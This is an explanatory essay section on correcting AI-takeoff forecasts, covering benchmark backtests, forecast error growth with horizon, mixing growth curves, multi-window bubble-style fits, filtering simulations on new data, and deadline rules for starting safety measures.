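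Alexander recommends the default only when a forecaster is truly ignorant. An engineer could have worked out that ramjets would reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h without asking how long airspeed records had been rising. AI forecasters are somewhere in between. They can estimate how many data centres companies will build over the next few years, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding new ways to use them.

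## How do forecasters correct for the horizon and for rolling updates?

Forecasters can test their method on past data instead of waiting for a takeoff to see whether it works. In a backtest, they pick an earlier date, fit the curve using only the data available then, and compare its forecasts with what happened next. Then they move the date forward and repeat. This shows how large the method's errors usually are and how fast they grow with the forecast horizon.

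### Testing a method on the past

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores, using 38 language models. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then used the first two to forecast the third and the first three to forecast the fourth.

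Two of the methods fit an S-curve directly to the benchmark scores. The other four first estimate a model's general ability, which tends to rise in a straight line, and then convert it into a score:

ability = c × (release date) + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

Here σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the forecaster estimates c, d, e and f from the data. The computing power used in training can replace the release date. To measure ability, Pimpale and colleagues tried both Elo ratings, which come from people's votes on which of two models answered better, and a composite of scores on other benchmarks. The table shows the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

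| Measure of ability | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct S-curve) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Composite of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They chose the method based on release date and Elo rating because both are public for almost every leading model. They used it to forecast scores for January 2026. The results at the end of 2025 were as follows.

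| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The first error is smaller than the backtest's typical error, and the second is much larger. The RE-Bench forecast assumed a simple set-up, so better tools and prompts may explain some of its error. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for the new practice of letting models compute for longer before answering. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a "reasoning" model, which works this way. A backtest on older models could not have shown how much longer computation would matter.

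These forecasts looked about a year ahead. For longer horizons, forecasters can borrow from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, backtested forecasts for 53 technologies, treating each as a random walk with a steady trend. In the simplest version, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by the same average amount each year, plus random noise with standard deviation K. A forecaster who estimates the trend from m years of data and looks τ years ahead should expect a squared error of

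K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the noise that will build up in future, and the second is the error in the estimated trend, which recurs in every year of the forecast. With seven years of data, the typical error is 1.1K one year ahead, 2.9K five years ahead and 4.9K ten years ahead.

If forecasters divide each past error by the size the formula predicts for its horizon, the scaled errors follow roughly the same distribution across technologies and horizons. Forecasters can then use many short-term errors to decide how wide the uncertainty range of a long-term forecast should be. This corrects for the length of the horizon, but only if the average growth rate stays constant, which it would not during a takeoff.

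Backtests also go wrong when the measure changes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven AI systems that METR tested on both its original and new tasks. Each doubling of the METR time horizon on the original tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). That ratio alone would shorten the original doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to about 137, close to the 131 that METR found with the new tasks. Someone who made a forecast with the original tasks and graded it with the new ones would mistake what was mostly a change in the test for faster AI progress.

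### Mixing curves and fitting windows

A forecaster who can't tell whether growth is exponential or superexponential can use both curves and give each a weight. The chance that the milestone arrives by date T is then

P(T) = w × P₁(T) + (1 − w) × P₂(T)

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances according to each curve and w is the weight on the first. The *AI 2027* timelines model did this when it gave about 45% of the weight to superexponential growth. It stops the forecast from depending entirely on one choice of curve, though the weights are themselves a judgement.

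However, mixing can make the median date less stable. Suppose one curve puts the milestone around the start of 2029 and the other around the start of 2034, each with a standard deviation of one year. If the forecaster modestly lowers the earlier curve's weight, from 60% to 40%, the median moves from the start of 2030 to the start of 2033, because there is little probability between the two peaks. The chance that the milestone arrives before 2032 falls from 61% to 41%, which better reflects how much the forecaster's opinion has changed.

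People who study financial bubbles handle fitting windows more systematically. Didier Sornette and his colleagues at ETH Zurich fit asset prices with a curve that rises and oscillates faster and faster towards a critical date, when they expect the bubble to end. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (2016) argues that one fitting window is not enough, because markets behave differently over different lengths of time and can change regime.

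Their confidence indicator uses many windows that all end on the same day. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (2019) gives the procedure:

1. Fix the end date and make a series of windows by moving the start date closer to it.
2. Set the range of parameter values to search.
3. Fit the curve to each window.
4. Count the fits that meet a set of conditions, such as a limit on how far away the critical date can be.
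5. Divide that number by the total number of windows.

If 150 of 200 windows give an acceptable fit, the indicator is 0.75. A low value means the apparent bubble depends on the start date the forecaster chose for the data.

*Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (2018) calculates the indicator separately for windows of 30 to 120 days, 100 to 240 days and 200 to 720 days. The long-window version was close to its maximum around Bitcoin's peak in December 2017. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the analysis was published after the crash.

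An AI forecaster could likewise fit an accelerating curve to METR time horizons from many start dates and report how often it fits well. This would be more informative than choosing 2019, 2023 or 2024 as the only start date. But a high share of good fits would not be the probability of a takeoff. Every window includes the latest models, so one misleading measurement of them could affect every fit.

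### Do several measures give independent answers?

In its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project used METR time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift to estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. Using several measures protects against the flaws of any one of them. METR time horizons, for instance, are easy to measure but hard to convert into a threshold for full automation.

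For uplift, by contrast, the predicted date depends more on the doubling time than on the threshold. In Kokotajlo's calculation, uplift rose from 2 to 20 in 21 months, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median figure in the group's full model, adds three and a half months. Shortening the doubling time from five months to three and a half brings the date forward by more than six months.

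Kokotajlo had some evidence for a doubling time shorter than the five months he chose. Anthropic's staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to three and a half months because the latest model was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly because colleagues he trusted thought growth was slower.

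The three measures gave him similar dates, but he picked the parameters for all of them, and they also share part of the calculation. In the group's full model, each measure only determines how much effective compute an AC needs. The model then uses the same projections of computing power and the same feedback from AI research to turn that requirement into a date, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates together. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift calculation before setting his.

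Forecasts of other technologies show that this kind of agreement can be misleading. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time, while under Wright's law they fall as total production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that in the vast majority of cases the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

If three methods are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the typical error by 42%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging reduces it by only 11%. I don't know the correlation here, but it is probably well above zero.

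The public evidence about AI progress is also concentrated in a few sources. In Costa's sample of 71 quantitative results from 16 sources, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. The sum of the squares of each source's share, a standard measure of concentration, is 0.542. The sample is therefore as concentrated as one split equally among 1.85 sources (1/0.542).

Revenue and uplift at least add evidence from outside METR's tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead puts many benchmarks on a common scale, so that a trend can continue after individual tests become too easy. Its trend corresponds to METR time horizons doubling about every five months.

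### Keeping only the simulations that match new data

A model with uncertain parameters produces thousands of possible histories. When new data arrive, forecasters can discard the histories that don't match and keep the rest, without changing the model. Lifland and colleagues did this in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. They kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold that month, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) became February 2027.

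They then also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which made the date later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, with the part above 1 doubling every 3.3 months, but the runs that matched only the November figure were typically growing even faster. Many of those runs also had AI with better research taste, at the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. Adding the May figure helps to show how quickly the feedback is growing, as well as how far it has gone.

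The 1.7 is much less certain than an exact filter implies. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that METR found Anthropic's score on a combined benchmark rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. That is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI but described that share as a guess. The table shows the AI-driven speed-up under different assumptions, with the share applied on a logarithmic scale.

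| Overall speed-up | If AI accounts for 80% | If AI accounts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

A better filter would weight each run by how well it fits this whole range, rather than keeping only the runs near 1.7.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the share is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more experiment compute when they become more productive. In a model that Tadepalli cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up progress 1.24-fold. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else.

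Tadepalli also doubts the productivity figures that other writers have used to support METR's estimate. If AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40% of their team's staff to keep the newest AI, which Tadepalli calculates is equivalent to working about 1.3 times as fast. This is far below seven, although the survey understates the benefit over having no AI because it compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model.

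A more basic problem with filtering is that it leaves few runs when the new data were very unlikely under the model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, so filtering 10,000 runs would leave fewer than 400. If a second condition removed nine-tenths of those, the median would be based on about 40 runs. Sampling error alone could then put it anywhere from roughly the 35th to the 65th percentile of the true distribution, though running more simulations would fix this.

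They would not fix a wrong model. The surviving runs match the data because the forecaster selected them for it, so their fit isn't evidence for the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in a model that gave the observed speed-up a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a rival that gave it a 40% chance. Multiplying each confidence by the matching chance gives 0.036 for the first model and 0.04 for the rival. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster's confidence in the first model should therefore fall to 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.04), or about 47%, and the filtered date from that model should get less than half the weight.

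Filtering is therefore a reasonable way to update the parameters, but a forecaster who reports only the filtered date hides the model's failure. Lifland and colleagues did report the low prior probability and tried to work out what their model had got wrong, but they reached no firm conclusion. They also compared the filtered date with simpler extrapolations, most of which gave later dates.

Davidson notes that the speed-up could come from unexpectedly large gains in coding, from better AI performance at other research work, or from something else. Two runs that match the same speed-up in November for different reasons can later diverge. If most of the gain comes from coding, for example, it may run out sooner, because the company still needs good research ideas once AI does all the coding.

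### Adjusting a scenario to the observed pace

A detailed scenario offers a simpler method of updating. The forecaster measures how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and stretches its timetable to match:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace

The table applies the formula to *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025, for several estimates of the pace.

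| Pace compared with the scenario | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | start of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 58% | spring 2028 | end of 2029 |

(At 75%, the AI Futures Project itself gives mid-2027 for the AC, slightly earlier than the start date here.)

This corrects a forecast that had the right sequence of events but the wrong speed. But the pace may not stay constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they used their model to adjust the 65% estimate and got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030, six months to a year later than before the adjustment.

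The estimate also depends heavily on which measure the forecaster uses and which prediction they compare it with. By mid-2025 the best SWE-bench Verified score had risen from 72% to 74.5%, about a fifth of the rise the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. METR time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, or about on schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve that the group had published alongside the scenario.

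A single pace can also miss changes in AI's contribution to research, which matters most for takeoff. The group's estimate of that contribution was behind the scenario in February 2026 and ahead of it by November, a change that an average across revenue, benchmarks and data centres could not have shown.

### Allowing for unknown mistakes

Even after these corrections, a model may omit something nobody has thought of. Lifland allowed for this in December 2025 by setting his median for the AC at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, setting his median for the superhuman coder at 2030 when the model gave December 2028. After the group found mistakes in that model, he thought his later date looked better. He made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

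He also widened the range, moving his 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Unknown mistakes in the model always justify a wider range, but they justify a later median only if they are more likely to make its dates too early than too late.

The evidence on that has been mixed. The old model's known mistakes mostly made its dates too early, but by August 2026 Lifland's median for the AC had moved to January 2030, earlier than the model's unadjusted date. The adjustment may still have been right, since the AC has not arrived and his later forecasts could be wrong too.

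Halstead made a similar adjustment in August to his model's probabilities, lowering the chance of an AC by January 2030 from about 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He would have got the same result by giving 20% of the weight to an unknown alternative with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Writing the adjustment this way makes it easier to check, because others can judge whether those numbers seem reasonable.

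### Asking a different question

Some of the movement in predicted dates comes from how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the predicted dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. The 2016 survey had found a similar gap of 77 years (2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations). A change of a few years between surveys means little unless the wording is identical.

Forecasts can also change depending on whether the question asks for a date or a probability. Alexander gives an example from the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Researchers gave 2020 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing an image classification task, but when asked for the chance that AI would do it by 2026, they also said 50%.

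Alexander then compared the 2016 and 2022 rounds on 32 narrower milestones. The predicted date for the median milestone had moved three years later over those six years, a drift of +0.5 years per year. He suspects that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as a few for an easy task or 50 for a very hard one, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. Respondents in 2022 put five of the milestones between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT met all five about three months later.

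Probabilities for fixed years avoid some of these problems. A forecaster who gives the chance of takeoff by 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2045 can answer the same questions every year. As 2030 approaches, they have to consider that less time remains, so they can't keep saying takeoff is the same number of years away. Forecasters should expect their revisions to these probabilities to average zero, which isn't true of median dates. The probabilities also show when two forecasters with the same median disagree about the next two years. But someone with no clear view of AI can still give a careless probability.

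Fixed-horizon questions keep the time between forecast and outcome constant. For example, a forecaster could predict every January the longest METR time horizon at the end of that year. The answers arrive soon enough to improve the next forecast. But they are weak evidence of whether growth will continue for five years, so these questions are better for testing a forecaster's estimate of the current pace than for dating a takeoff.

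For some decisions, nobody needs to predict the date at all, because planners can go by the current doubling time of software quality instead, as Li and colleagues suggest. In their example, a government or company that wants a 95% chance of finishing a safety measure before the singularity has to start while

current expected doubling time ≥ time needed / 2.148

The table shows what this means for responses of different lengths.

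| Time needed | Latest doubling time at which to start | Mean time to singularity at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 5.6 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 11.2 months | 47 months |

The response has to begin when the average time remaining is about twice as long as the work will take. The rule doesn't use a calendar date, so forecasters don't have to keep revising one. It still depends on the feedback strength. Forecasters can't plug in METR's 3.6-month doubling time directly, because time horizons and software quality are different quantities.

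Anthropic already has a commitment that works somewhat like this. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold that is met when AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic already had.

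METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, so people can disagree about whether they have crossed an exact threshold. Measuring the pace also took METR 11 weeks, or about two and a half months. If a 12-month response can't start until a similar investigation ends, the two together take 14.5 months. In Li and colleagues' model, the investigation would then have to begin while the doubling time was still at least 6.8 months.
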